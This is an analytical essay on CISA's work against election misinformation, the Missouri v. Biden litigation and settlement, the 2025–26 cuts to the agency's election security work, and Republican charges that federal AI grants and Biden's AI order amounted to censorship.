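In January 2021 CISA replaced the task force with an MDM team of about 15 full-time and part-time staff. Bob Kolasky, who ran the agency's National Risk Management Center, explained the change in a column the next year, writing that false information from "both foreign and domestic bad actors" was a security risk and that the old task force had not acknowledged this. CISA officials told the DHS inspector general that the team could also respond to current events such as the pandemic.

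Scully's staff had already forwarded posts without regard to their origin in 2020, so the new name mostly turned CISA's existing practice into official policy. In November 2021 Jen Easterly, whom Biden had appointed to run CISA, said that "the most critical infrastructure is our cognitive infrastructure". If what people think counts as infrastructure, CISA could take up almost any subject. When lawyers later asked Scully whether critical infrastructure included cognitive infrastructure, he answered "not through national policy".

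Some of the people CISA was trying to help also had doubts. The National Association of Secretaries of State and the National Association of State Election Directors, whose members run elections, recommended that CISA stop working on false election claims. They said that so much of the material was domestic, and that it was often difficult to tell whether a foreign adversary was involved.

CISA also took outside advice. Its Cybersecurity Advisory Committee, set up in June 2021, had a subcommittee on misinformation and disinformation by May 2022. Kate Starbird, a University of Washington professor who had helped lead EIP, chaired the subcommittee. Its other members included Vijaya Gadde, who headed legal and safety policy at Twitter, and Suzanne Spaulding, a homeland security specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Neither Starbird nor Gadde was a detached adviser,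 because Twitter received CISA's reports and Starbird's university belonged to EIP, which also sent such reports.

In June 2022, while DHS was still reviewing the Board, the subcommittee recommended that CISA concentrate on falsehoods that undermine "critical functions", which it said included elections, the courts and public health. It also advised CISA to respond quickly and openly, help correct false claims, and support outside organisations doing similar work. The Senate committee presents this as advice on how to "target Americans' speech". The recommendations it quotes are mainly about what CISA should say and whom it should help, and none of them is to ask a platform to remove anything. But covering the courts and public health would have taken CISA much further from the voting machines and databases in Johnson's definition. The subcommittee disbanded in 2023.

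### Missouri v. Biden

Missouri and Louisiana sued on 5 May 2022, eight days after DHS announced the Board. Five people joined them in August: three doctors who had disputed official COVID policy; Jill Hines, a Louisiana health activist; and Jim Hoft, who owns the right-wing news site the Gateway Pundit. The plaintiffs sued dozens of officials and agencies. CISA was a fairly small part of the case, most of which concerned the White House and vaccines.

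On 4 July 2023 Judge Terry Doughty of the federal district court in Louisiana issued a preliminary injunction, an order meant to hold until trial. It barred the White House, the surgeon general, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the FBI, CISA and others from urging platforms to remove protected speech. Doughty found that these bodies had probably coerced the platforms or "significantly encouraged" them, so much that the platforms' decisions became the government's own. The "significantly encouraged" part of the test comes from *Blum v. Yaretsky*, a case about nursing homes.

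The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court above him, narrowed the order on 8 September and left CISA out of it. The judges had found no threats in CISA's messages and no clear evidence that platforms moderated posts because CISA asked. The plaintiffs requested a rehearing, and on 3 October the same judges added CISA to the injunction. They gave two reasons in the revised *State of Missouri v. Biden* (2023). CISA had been the main organiser of the FBI's contacts with the platforms, and had worked with the FBI to push them towards rules against hacked material. Its switchboarding had also, in the judges' view, gone beyond relaying what election officials sent in practice.

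The plaintiffs' lawyers at the New Civil Liberties Alliance called the decision a victory over "Government Social Media Censorship" in a press release (NCLA, 2023). *5th Circuit Continues To 5th Circuit* (2023), from the technology news site Techdirt, complained that the judges had reversed themselves in a single new paragraph with "basically no explanation whatsoever". The judges had reversed themselves in under a month, but even in October they held only that CISA had encouraged the platforms, not that it had coerced them.

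The Supreme Court suspended the injunction, took the case, and reversed on 26 June 2024 by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion addresses only standing, the rule that only someone with a suitable injury of their own may sue. The plaintiffs wanted an order governing future conduct, so they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict their speech because of a particular agency's actions. To use past restrictions as evidence, they had to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a topic before that platform restricted a plaintiff's speech on it.

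The claim against CISA depended on Hoft, the only plaintiff who wanted to post about elections. He pointed to a CISA spreadsheet of flagged posts that listed an article from his site. It showed that EIP, not CISA, had alerted Twitter to the article, and it did not show whether Twitter had acted on the alert. Hoft also blamed the government's warnings about hacked material for Twitter's removal of a tweet. But the tweet was his brother's, and Hoft's own statement to the court showed that Twitter had removed it under a rule against sharing intimate pictures without consent.

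Barrett also wrote that many of Doughty's findings of fact "unfortunately appear to be clearly erroneous". Her examples concern the White House, the CDC and Facebook, so they do not show whether she thought the same of his findings about CISA. The majority accepted that officials had "played a role in at least some" of the platforms' decisions and expressed no view on whether the Fifth Circuit had used the right test, so the ruling did not clear the government.

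Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, thought that Hines at least had standing and that the Court should have decided the free speech question. He wrote that White House officials had berated Facebook for months, hinted at consequences and got it to change its rules. He called this conduct "blatantly unconstitutional" and warned that officials would learn that a coercive campaign "may get by" if it was sophisticated enough. His dissent is often quoted against the whole "censorship" effort, but he limited it to the White House, the surgeon general's office, Facebook and Hines, and it contains no finding about CISA.

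The case then went back to Doughty, who in November 2024 allowed the plaintiffs to seek more evidence that they had standing. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump signed an executive order that accused the previous administration of censorship, and the court put the search for evidence on hold. Two of the doctors left the lawsuit because they had taken jobs in the departments they were suing. Jayanta Bhattacharya became director of the National Institutes of Health, and Martin Kulldorff took a post in the health department.

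The remaining parties signed a settlement on 23 March 2026, and Doughty accepted it two days later, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026). For ten years, CISA, the CDC and the surgeon general may not threaten Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn or YouTube with punishment to make them remove protected speech. They also may not "unilaterally direct or veto" a platform's moderation decisions. Both restrictions cover only the plaintiffs' own posts. If an agency violates them, the plaintiffs must first give it fifteen business days to fix the breach, and the court can then only order it to withdraw the offending statement.

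CISA could start switchboarding again without breaking this decree, which still allows it to give platforms information. DiResta, who worked on EIP, argues that the decree preserves the agencies' right "to do what they actually did", and the text supports her claim in CISA's case.

Sen. Eric Schmitt's office claimed much more for the settlement, announcing in *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) that it "Concludes Federal Government Censored Americans' Protected Speech". Schmitt had brought the case as Missouri's attorney general. The decree, filed in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, does quote Trump's executive order to that effect, but the parties also agreed that the settlement should not be read as evidence or an admission. By March 2026 the government did not want to contest the accusation. After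 four years of litigation, no ruling still in force holds that CISA violated the First Amendment, and no court has held that it didn't.

### The Senate report and the inspector general

On 29 September 2025 Cruz's staff published their report on CISA, and on 8 October the committee held a hearing on the same theme, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Shut Your App* (2025). The report is the work of the Republican majority's staff, and its subtitle accuses Biden of turning CISA into "the Thought Police". It has four findings:

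- CISA went beyond the First Amendment and its own authority by pressuring companies to act against protected speech.
- It developed programmes to monitor and flag content, then in effect outsourced them.
- It expanded this work without any challenge from the companies or the DHS inspector general.
- It gave evasive answers when the inspector general looked into the work.

The staff report's evidence that CISA pressured companies is its weakest part. The staff write that CISA "directly instructed" companies to moderate particular posts, citing a summary by a lawyer for Twitter. The summary lists occasions when CISA raised "direct concerns" or passed on an official's email and Twitter "took action". Twitter may have been following instructions, but it may also have acted on tips it found useful. The Fifth Circuit reviewed a much larger record, with considerable sympathy for the plaintiffs,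 and did not find that CISA had coerced companies.

The companies' replies, which the committee printed at the back, don't help its case either. Meta wrote that "our content moderation decisions are our own". Google denied that it had ever partnered with CISA on moderation. Yahoo said that CISA had contacted it only about cybersecurity, and Reddit told the staff that it had played no part in takedown requests. These companies were unlikely to admit that they had obeyed orders, so their denials prove little, but the committee had hoped for such admissions. Twitter, the company with the most to tell, is not among those the committee says it wrote to.

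The claim about outsourcing has stronger evidence. CISA stopped switchboarding in 2022, but EIP and the Center for Internet Security kept reporting posts through that year's elections. Scully testified that CISA had put the two in touch because they were "working on the same mission". When one platform complained about duplicate reports, CISA talked to both groups about how to avoid them. This arrangement was closer to a division of labour than CISA's defenders usually admit. DHS was also the main source of the $38.1 million that the Center received from the government in 2022. But the committee gives only the total, and the Center also works on cybersecurity, so the figure doesn't show how much, if anything, the government paid for reporting posts.

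On CISA's legal authority I think the committee has the better of the argument.

 

The statute defines critical infrastructure as "systems and assets" vital to the country, and public confidence in an election is neither. When the committee's staff asked DHS in January 2024 which law allowed the work, the department took three months to reply and cited none. Geoffrey Hale, who had supervised Scully, told them he could not name a provision because he was not a lawyer, but that CISA's authority "has been sufficient" for what it did. CISA's defenders can answer that the committee asked a loaded question, because it asked for a power to "censor". They can argue that an agency needs only a power to share information in order to forward emails and correct rumours, and that Congress did tell CISA to coordinate with bodies outside the federal government. That answer works well for false claims about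 where to vote, but less well for claims about COVID or the courts. None of the rulings in *Missouri v. Biden* was decided on whether CISA had legal authority for the work.

The committee asked the companies whether they had analysed CISA's legal authority before dealing with it, and none reported having done so. This is less damning than the staff suggest, because a company doesn't need legal analysis to read an agency's emails. The inspector general does have a duty to oversee DHS, but the office's silence about CISA's legal authority isn't evidence for or against it. Its auditors had set out to examine how well DHS coordinated its work against disinformation, and they took for granted that the department should counter false claims from both foreign and domestic sources. Their 2022 audit showed that they thought it coordinated too little.

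The accusation that CISA was evasive rests on two episodes. In the first, the auditors asked CISA on 23 June 2021 for its contacts at the social media companies, and asked again on 7 July. CISA instead told the companies about the audit. A Meta executive relayed this in a group chat, along with CISA's warning that it would be "a pretty tricky context" in which to answer questions. By 14 July the auditors had dropped the request, writing that they would not approach the contacts "if they do not want to talk to us". They later told the committee that CISA had moved too slowly for their deadline, and that the companies' views were not integral to the audit. Cruz's staff write that CISA delayed "for months", although the dated emails they cite cover three weeks. Still, an agency under audit should not warn potential witnesses that their answers could be awkward.

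The second episode involved lawyers at DHS headquarters, not CISA. The auditors had made one recommendation, that DHS write a unified strategy against disinformation. They closed it in June 2023 after receiving a memo in which the department's general counsel set up a legal group on emerging technology. It is not clear how such a group amounted to a strategy against disinformation, and it never met. DHS did not tell the inspector general that it had shelved the plan, and for months it refused to give the committee the memo. The general counsel revived the group in May 2024, mainly to deal with AI. The committee had found something close to a false assurance by the department, but the episode does not show whether CISA suppressed anyone's speech.

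The larger problem with the report is that the task force, the meetings with companies, the Maryland emails and the founding of EIP all date from Trump's first term, as the staff acknowledge in passing. Biden's appointees broadened the work's scope, used worse terminology for it, and ended switchboarding.

Democrats have also simplified the story. Sen. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, called the report "a cynical effort to distract" from Trump's own intimidation of broadcasters and platforms in his office's *Warner Responds to Partisan Attack on CISA* (2025). He defended the Biden officials' "good faith efforts to tip social media platforms to foreign influence campaigns". That describes some of the work, but not switchboarding, in which CISA forwarded posts without asking whether they were foreign, according to Scully's testimony.

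### CISA's withdrawal before the 2024 election

Scully testified that the decision to stop switchboarding apparently came from Easterly. The Senate committee dates it to early 2022 and the Supreme Court to mid-2022. Scully's stated reasons were that the work was "very resource intensive" and not a role that CISA necessarily wanted, rather than constitutional doubts. CISA continued to coordinate the regular meetings with companies through the 2022 midterms.

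The government later told the Supreme Court that CISA would not resume switchboarding for the 2024 election. This helped decide the case, because Hoft could hardly show that a practice CISA had stopped was about to harm him. It also meant that the justices did not have to decide whether the practice was lawful.

CISA thus went into the 2024 election without the practice its critics objected to most, but it had never conceded that their objections had merit. One director had ended the practice because of workload, and the next could restore it, so people who believed that CISA had censored them could not be sure it had ended for good. Ending the practice also did not protect the agency's remaining work on false claims, which the Trump administration began to cut in early 2025.

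## The cuts to CISA's disinformation work, 2025 to 2026

### The censorship order and the first staff on leave

By January 2025 CISA was spending very little on its disinformation work. Brandon Wales, its former executive director, told a House hearing that month that the last estimate of this spending was under $2 million, out of a budget of about $3 billion, according to CyberScoop's *CISA election, disinformation officials placed on administrative leave, sources say*. Kristi Noem, Trump's nominee for Homeland Security secretary, still singled out the work at her confirmation hearing on 17 January, saying that CISA had "gotten far off mission" and had "meddled" in misinformation and disinformation.

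Three days later Trump signed *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship* (2025), an executive order in which he accused the Biden administration of censoring Americans online, often by putting "substantial coercive pressure" on social media companies. No ruling then in force supported the charge of censorship by coercion.

Trump's order forbids federal employees to do anything that would "unconstitutionally abridge" a citizen's speech, which the First Amendment already forbade. Its practical effect came from its provisions on past conduct, which make it federal policy to "correct past misconduct" and direct the attorney general to investigate the previous four years. Trump did not name CISA, and a four-year investigation would not cover the 2020 campaign, when CISA forwarded Maryland's tweets to Twitter. Experts quoted in WBHM's *A White House order claims to end 'censorship.'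 What does that mean?* worried that the administration would use the order to punish civil servants and researchers who study propaganda.

Less than three weeks later, CISA staff began receiving notices of paid administrative leave. Reporters counted different groups. The Washington Post found at least seven people who worked on foreign disinformation, in a story the Daily Herald ran as *Trump administration cuts teams that fight foreign election interference*. A source told CyberScoop that there were eight, including two who had left the disinformation team but still worked at DHS. The usual figure of 17 comes from AP's *US cyber agency puts election security staffers who worked with the states*, which covers election security staff more broadly.

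DHS told Nextgov/FCW, for its article *CISA staff focused on disinformation and influence operations put on leave*, that it had put people who had worked on MDM or foreign influence operations on leave while it evaluated CISA's election work. That reason doesn't fit ten of the 17 very well. They were regional election security specialists whom CISA had hired before the 2024 election to work with local election offices around the country. According to Dark Reading's *CISA Places Election Security Staffers on Leave* (2025), they taught officials about cyber threats as well as misinformation, so DHS could say that its reason covered them. But Michael Adams, Kentucky's Republican secretary of state, praised them for helping county clerks check "their physical security and their cyber hygiene", which is the work Noem was supposedly steering CISA back to.

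### The pause in election security work

On 14 February Bridget Bean, CISA's acting director, sent staff a memo announcing a review of every position and programme that touched election security, going back to Trump's first term. She wrote that CISA had to focus "exclusively on executing its cyber and physical security mission". The memo also ended funding for the Election Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC), which warned election officials in one state about attacks under way in another. Hours later CISA fired more than 130 probationary employees, about 4% of its staff, according to CBS News' *Election systems feared to be vulnerable as Trump administration cuts workers*.

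On 4 March, CISA wrote to Joseph Morelle, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees elections. CISA (2025) said that it had completed an initial review, under Trump's order, of its MDM work and was taking "appropriate actions" against employees who had taken part in that work. It had also paused all its other election security work while reviewing it.

The letter mentions censorship only in connection with the first review. It says that EI-ISAC's federally funded work no longer matched the department's priorities. Critics of CISA could have distrusted EI-ISAC because the Center for Internet Security, which ran it, had also reported posts to platforms, but CISA didn't make that argument. CISA said the Center was free to run EI-ISAC with other money, but the Center announced that it could no longer support it.

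CISA also promised that election officials would still get security assessments, help planning for incidents, and tabletop exercises, in which officials rehearse an emergency. Noem repeated the promise on 7 March. But Votebeat's *U.S. agency has stopped supporting states on election security, official confirms* (2025) reports that CISA pulled out of a tour of two Arizona counties in mid-February and had missed tours in eight of the state's fifteen counties by early March. Adrian Fontes, Arizona's Democratic secretary of state, wrote to Noem that his office was getting "complete radio silence" from everyone at CISA except one person.

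CISA said it did not plan to publish its review. In July Morelle and Senator Alex Padilla, also a Democrat, were still asking for a copy. In their letter, they said they had heard that CISA staff might be afraid to work with election officials "for fear of retribution" (Office of Senator Padilla, 2025). That is second-hand, but it would explain how services could remain officially available while Arizona heard nothing.

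### The Krebs memorandum

Christopher Krebs ran CISA during Trump's first term until Trump fired him in November 2020, after Krebs publicly rejected claims of widespread election fraud. On 9 April 2025, in the White House's *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*, Trump ordered agencies to revoke any security clearance Krebs still held and to suspend, pending a review, clearances held by people at organisations associated with him. The only organisation he named was SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company where Krebs was then an executive, according to The Record's *Trump orders probe of former CISA Director Chris Krebs over alleged censorship* (2025).

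Trump wrote that CISA under Krebs had "recruited and coerced" social media companies and had worked covertly to hide the controversy over Hunter Biden's laptop. He cited no evidence for either claim, and the Fifth Circuit had not found coercion by CISA. He also extended the censorship charge to Krebs's contradiction of his claims about the 2020 election, accusing Krebs of having "falsely and baselessly denied that the 2020 election was rigged and stolen". Krebs had been speaking for his agency, which the law allows, and the failure of dozens of lawsuits over the 2020 result supports what he said.

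The memorandum also ordered an evaluation of everything CISA had done over the previous six years. Unlike the January order, it covered the 2020 campaign and therefore the conduct of Trump's first administration. The attorney general and the homeland security secretary were to write a joint report on the findings. Padilla and Morelle asked about the report's status in July.

### From 17 people to about 1,000

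CISA had about 3,400 employees in February 2025 and had lost roughly a third of them, around 1,000 people, by that October. The 17 on leave in February were less than 2% of that loss, and even closing the whole MDM operation would have saved under a thousandth of the budget.

Much of the reduction was part of Trump's effort to shrink the whole federal government and had nothing to do with speech. CISA's employees could take the same deferred resignation offer as other civil servants, and Votebeat also attributed the February firings to the government-wide cuts.

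The disinformation staff mostly left through reassignment. DHS began ordering CISA employees into jobs at other parts of the department, such as Immigration and Customs Enforcement, FEMA, and the service that guards federal buildings. Some of the jobs were across the country, and refusing one could be grounds for dismissal. Cybersecurity Dive, citing several anonymous officials, reported that the election security team received the first orders. A former official knew of nobody in the core group on leave over their election disinformation work who had not received one.

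The orders then spread to people with no obvious link to elections, including CISA's chief meteorologist, who worked on protecting infrastructure from extreme weather, and an employee who responded to ransomware attacks. An official said DHS had moved the ransomware specialist because of his association with Jen Easterly, Biden's CISA director.

In October 2025, during a government shutdown, DHS laid off 176 employees, most of them at CISA. A spokesperson said that under Biden the agency had been "focused on censorship, branding and electioneering" and that the layoffs would help get it "back on mission". The layoffs affected the division that managed relations with outside partners, the division that ran CISA's round-the-clock watch centre, and a unit that helped protect chemical plants. DHS could argue that the first division's work was connected to censorship, because the Senate committee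 had objected to CISA's dealings with outside groups. It would be hard to argue this about the chemical unit, so DHS was now using the censorship charge to justify cuts far outside the work that had provoked it.

Trump's 2027 budget would cut another $700 million from CISA, which could mean 900 more layoffs, according to the ProPublica investigation *Trump appointees asked federal cybersecurity agency to secretly acquire a voting machine* (Salon, 2026). The $700 million is at least 350 times what Wales said CISA had spent on disinformation.

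### The FBI and the State Department

Attorney General Pam Bondi dissolved the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force on 5 February 2025, her first day in office. The bureau had set it up in 2017, after Russia's interference in the 2016 election, to uncover covert campaigns by foreign governments. Bondi wrote that closing it would free resources and "end risks of further weaponization and abuses of prosecutorial discretion". Conservatives had accused the task force, like CISA, of disguised censorship, and the Fifth Circuit had objected to some of the FBI's contacts with platforms. But exposing a Russian operation is much easier to defend than forwarding Americans' posts, and Bondi could have ended those contacts while keeping the investigators.

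In April 2025 the State Department closed the successor to its Global Engagement Center. The Federalist's *Trump's Next Target In Dismantling The Censorship Complex Is CISA* (2025) welcomed this as the end of the Center itself, which The Federalist says had censored the outlet. The article urged Congress to write the administration's policies into law so that a later president could not rebuild what Trump had closed.

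### What election officials objected to

Noem had a reasonable case for ending the disinformation work. If CISA lacked legal authority for it, as the Senate committee argued, she did not need to show that anyone had been censored. But that argument doesn't apply to the alerts about hackers or the security checks on election offices, which the 2017 designation of election infrastructure clearly covers.

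Most officials defended CISA's cyber and physical security services. In February 2025 the National Association of Secretaries of State sent Noem a letter on behalf of nearly 40 chief election officials, asking her to keep them. The association had once advised CISA to drop its work on false claims, so its members could oppose those cuts without contradicting themselves. Even a well-funded state can't easily replace CISA's broader view of the threats. Al Schmidt, Pennsylvania's secretary of state, told CBS News that "no state has a national or global perspective" on them.

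Some local officials also valued the disinformation work. Dana Lewis, a Republican who was then the recorder of a rural Arizona county, called it "invaluable" and said that CISA had supplied handouts to help voters find reliable information. Her staff and CISA also told each other about inaccurate claims online. Kim Wyman, a Republican former secretary of state of Washington who later led CISA's election security work under Biden, expected small and medium-sized counties to suffer most from the cuts. Wyman had run the programme and Lewis had benefited from it, so neither was neutral, but support for it wasn't confined to Democrats.

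Kris Warner, West Virginia's Republican secretary of state, was more relaxed. He told the Associated Press in September 2026 that CISA had kept checking his public websites for free, and that he saw the agency "as a resource and not as a service provider". His office had also hired a departing CISA election adviser, which helped fill any gap.

### The 2026 midterms

The November 2025 state elections gave an early indication of the cuts' effects. In September, CISA had told California that it was leaving a joint task force that supported county election offices. Mississippi, whose secretary of state is a Republican, held its elections without CISA's involvement, and Pennsylvania relied on it much less than before. Karnowski and Smyth (2025) also report in *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections lead to midterm* that Los Angeles County still received threat intelligence,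 network monitoring and security tests, though local offices now had to pay for some services.

For most of the 2026 campaign, CISA did little with the states. Ryan Macias, an election security specialist who had consulted for the agency, told ProPublica that this work was "literally nonexistent" until mid-September. On a call in August, Fontes told two CISA officials that he did not trust them. He said afterwards that they had admitted it was too late to do anything for 2026.

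CISA published an election security plan on 24 September, 40 days before the vote and more than a month after the date that Markwayne Mullin, Noem's successor, had promised. The 13-page plan covers hacked databases, insider threats and bomb threats but includes no specific warning about Russia, Iran or China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *40 days to midterms, election officials say new U.S. cyber plan comes* (2026), Minnesota expected to spend about $250,000 on private firms to test its systems, which CISA used to do. In Michigan, a voting rights group had hired former CISA employees to train clerks.

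Many states also no longer trusted the federal government with their information, and restoring CISA's budget would not have fixed that by November. While reviving debunked theories about the 2020 election, the administration had declassified records that included sensitive material states had given to CISA. ProPublica, citing two former officials, reported that DHS appointees had asked CISA in 2025 to secretly obtain a voting machine, hack it and report the results for the White House. Staff refused, saying it was impossible. State officials had public reasons for distrust as well, including Trump's repeated claims of fraud.

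*Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by the last weeks before the midterms, cooperation between Washington, the states and companies was weakening just as AI made deceptive messages cheaper to produce. Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026) quotes a CNN report that the channels for passing on information about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016. The intelligence agencies were still tracking Russia, China and Iran, but cuts had made it harder to get their findings to the people running the election. In 2024, CISA set up a war room on Election Day and updated reporters every few hours. The New York Times expected the agency to be "largely absent" this time, according to Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

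Voting on 3 November went fairly smoothly. *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a bomb threat briefly moved voting outdoors at one Ohio polling place, and that equipment problems in New York and Florida led to unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering. The best-known case was a scanner fault in Westchester County, New York. In earlier years CISA might have answered the rumour on its "Rumor vs. Reality" page. Instead, both candidates in the congressional race there told voters not to be put off, and Mike Lawler, the Republican, wrote that "every ballot will be counted", according to NPR's *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference* (2026). Suspicious Republicans may well have trusted him more than they would have trusted CISA.

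I don't think one calm day shows whether the cuts did harm. States had spent their own money on replacements, and a covert foreign campaign may come to light only months later. In 2024, federal officials debunked fake videos, linked to Russia, that seemed to show election workers destroying ballots. Fewer people now look for such videos, so an absence of reports is less reassuring than it used to be.

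### What CISA kept

Because CISA exists by statute, Trump could shrink it but could not close it on his own, the way Mayorkas had closed the Board. CISA kept its main job of defending federal networks and critical infrastructure, and its Cybersecurity Division had no layoffs in October 2025. However, it had no Senate-confirmed director. The nomination of Trump's choice, Sean Plankey, had stalled, and a Democratic senator had placed a hold on it.

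The statute did less to protect particular kinds of work. Senior Democrats on the committees that oversee elections pointed out that the law "clearly directs" CISA to work on elections, but the law did not prevent the pause in February 2025. CISA later resumed some election security work. In September 2026, DHS advertised free services that included threat information, technical advice and vulnerability scanning, but it did not mention help against false claims.

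Mullin said in the announcement, published by Tulsa Today as *Election Infrastructure Security Plan* (2026), that CISA had "returned to its core mission". In the same announcement, DHS said CISA's work helps to "protect public confidence in the voting process". The advisers who reviewed the Board in 2022 had given much the same reason for countering disinformation about elections.

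## How the censorship charge was extended to AI bodies

### The Track F grants

House Republicans had accused a federal AI programme of censorship well before CISA lost its first staff. Their target was the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the research at American universities. In 2021 NSF's Convergence Accelerator, which aims to turn research into usable products quickly, opened a funding track called Trust and Authenticity in Communication Systems, or Track F. NSF said that families and businesses rely on electronic communication for things like finding work and assessing security threats, and that misinformation puts these at risk.

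The Accelerator funds teams in two phases. Teams first get nine months to turn an idea into a proof of concept, and NSF then gives some of them a much larger grant to build it. In 2021 NSF put $21 million into 28 first-phase teams, an average of $750,000 each, though some of those teams were in a separate track on the ocean economy.

The Track F teams built very different tools. WiseDex, from the University of Michigan, was an AI tool for the platforms. The Senate Commerce Committee described CourseCorrect, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, as a dashboard on which public officials could spot "trending misinformation" and "strategically correct" it. George Washington University designed a therapy toolkit and a digital reporting assistant for journalists who believed they were targets of harassment campaigns.

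Other teams worked on education. The University of Washington Information School's *‘Co-Designing for Trust’ team receives NSF Convergence Accelerator Phase 2 funding* (2022) describes workshops with librarians, teachers, students, journalists and Black-led organisations, mainly in Texas and Washington state, to develop resources that help people judge what they read. In *H/H, partners awarded $5M in NSF Convergence Accelerator*, Hacks/Hackers announced a second-phase grant for the Analysis and Response Toolkit for Trust, which it was building with University of Washington researchers.

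Of these, only WiseDex was meant to help platforms decide what to do about posts. A dashboard for corrections leaves the original post up, and free speech advocates usually recommend answering false claims rather than removing them.

### The House report of February 2024

On 6 February 2024 the House Judiciary Committee and its Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government published *The Weaponization of the National Science Foundation*. Jim Jordan, an Ohio Republican, chaired both. The report alleged that NSF was paying for AI tools that governments and large platforms could use to censor speech "at scale", and had spent years trying to hide this from the press and Congress.

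They concentrated on four recipients. According to NewsBusters, a site run by the conservative Media Research Center, Wisconsin had received $5.75 million for CourseCorrect, and the nonprofit Meedan had received the same amount for a project called Co-Insights. Michigan had received $750,000 for WiseDex, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had received $750,000 for a project called Search Lit.

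The best evidence for the charge concerned Michigan. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the WiseDex team's pitch offered large platforms a way to outsource the responsibility for censorship, so the word came from the team, not from Jordan's staff. But a pitch shows only what a team hoped to sell, and NSF seems not to have been convinced. Michigan's $750,000 matches a first-phase grant, while Wisconsin and Meedan had clearly received the extra $5 million of the second phase. NSF therefore seems to have stopped funding the project closest to content moderation after the trial stage.

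The evidence against MIT concerned the researchers' attitudes. The investigators found emails in which grantees claimed that Americans "cannot effectively sort truth from fiction online", and that people who read the Bible and the Constitution were vulnerable to misinformation. Jordan said this amounted to telling such people "you're the problem". The emails would worry anyone whose posts these researchers were going to judge, but they don't show that the researchers judged any posts.

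Critics gave different totals for the money involved, depending on what they counted. The four recipients accounted for $13 million of the nearly $40 million that House investigators attributed to NSF's work in this area. In its coverage of the hearing, The Dakotan (2024) cited a similar figure, $38.8 million, from a November 2022 report by the Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against internet censorship. Ted Cruz's staff on the Senate Commerce Committee later counted over a hundred grants worth more than $66 million. Their examples include the therapy toolkit for harassed journalists, so this highest total is a poor measure of spending on tools for removing posts.

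The subcommittee held a hearing the day it released its report. At the same time, another House panel was questioning Tess DeBlanc-Knowles, an NSF official, about AI. Darrell Issa, a California Republican who sat on both panels, asked her whether there was "any real difference" between paying to abridge speech and abridging it directly. There would be little difference if NSF had paid someone to take posts down. But NSF had paid for prototypes, so Issa also needed to show that a platform had used one against somebody's post. Cruz's staff later wrote that the tools "were pushed to Big Tech companies to adopt and integrate", but they name no company in that passage that adopted one.

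NewsBusters complained that no other Republican on the second panel raised censorship. In early 2024, then, the idea that federal AI work threatened free speech was still the concern of one subcommittee and its allies rather than the party's usual position on AI.

Hours after the report came out, Jordan subpoenaed NSF. He told its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, that the agency "has not produced the highest priority documents", according to the Washington Examiner's *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024). Three senior Democrats on the House science committee replied the next day in *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee* (2024), published by the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee. They accused Jordan of a year-long campaign to intimidate scientists who study media literacy and said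 their own committee had exclusive jurisdiction over NSF. The term "media literacy" describes the University of Washington's workshops well but WiseDex poorly, and the question of jurisdiction has no bearing on the allegation.

The political argument over these grants ended with the change of government. In April 2025 NSF announced that it would no longer support research on combating misinformation, disinformation or malinformation that could be used to infringe Americans' protected speech, and it began cancelling grants that did not fit its new priorities. By then the second-phase Track F grants were more than two years old. In April 2026 the administration dismissed the members of the National Science Board. MRC Free Speech America (2026), the Media Research Center's free speech project, counted this as a victory over "AI-powered censorship", but the board sets policy for all of NSF's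 work, and Track F was a small part of that.

### From censorship by AI to censorship of AI

The February report was about officials using AI to censor people. A second accusation was developing alongside it, that officials were censoring AI systems by influencing what they say. Supporting the first accusation requires showing that somebody removed a post with the help of a government-funded tool, while supporting the second requires showing that a model stopped giving an answer because an official objected to it.

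Critics making the second accusation relied mainly on President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023. In it, he told agencies to study AI's risks and write guidance, and the Commerce Department created the US institute as part of the same effort. Critics have since quoted the order's definition of "red-teaming", a term for attacking a system to find its weaknesses, as a search for flaws that include "harmful or discriminatory outputs".

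At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, weeks after Biden signed his executive order on AI, Donald Trump promised to cancel it on his first day back in office and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. The second promise responded to the first accusation, that the government was having people's posts removed, since Biden had not told any agency to do this with AI. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back, and signed his own order against federal censorship the same day.

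*Censorship's Next Frontier*, which Jordan's subcommittee had published a month earlier, on 18 December 2024, makes the second accusation in full. It argues that the Biden administration regulated new AI models "directly and indirectly" by pressing companies to advance equity, stop "algorithmic discrimination" and reduce "harmful and biased outputs". It says companies then "raced to comply with the government's directives", even letting officials inspect models before release.

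Some of the phrases they collected have more to do with speech than others. "Algorithmic discrimination" usually means conduct that anti-discrimination law has long covered, such as using software to reject job applicants because of their race. "Biased outputs" is closer to the censorship charge. People will disagree about which chatbot answers on immigration or policing are biased, much as they disagree about whether a true claim lacks context. An official who pressed a company to correct that kind of bias would be taking a side in a political argument.

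The subcommittee's evidence that companies "raced to comply" is weaker. Letting officials examine a model before release is a real concession, and free speech lawyers ought to watch it because officials could object to the model's answers before the public had seen them. But access doesn't show what the officials asked for. To show censorship, the subcommittee needed at least one case in which officials had objected to a lawful answer.

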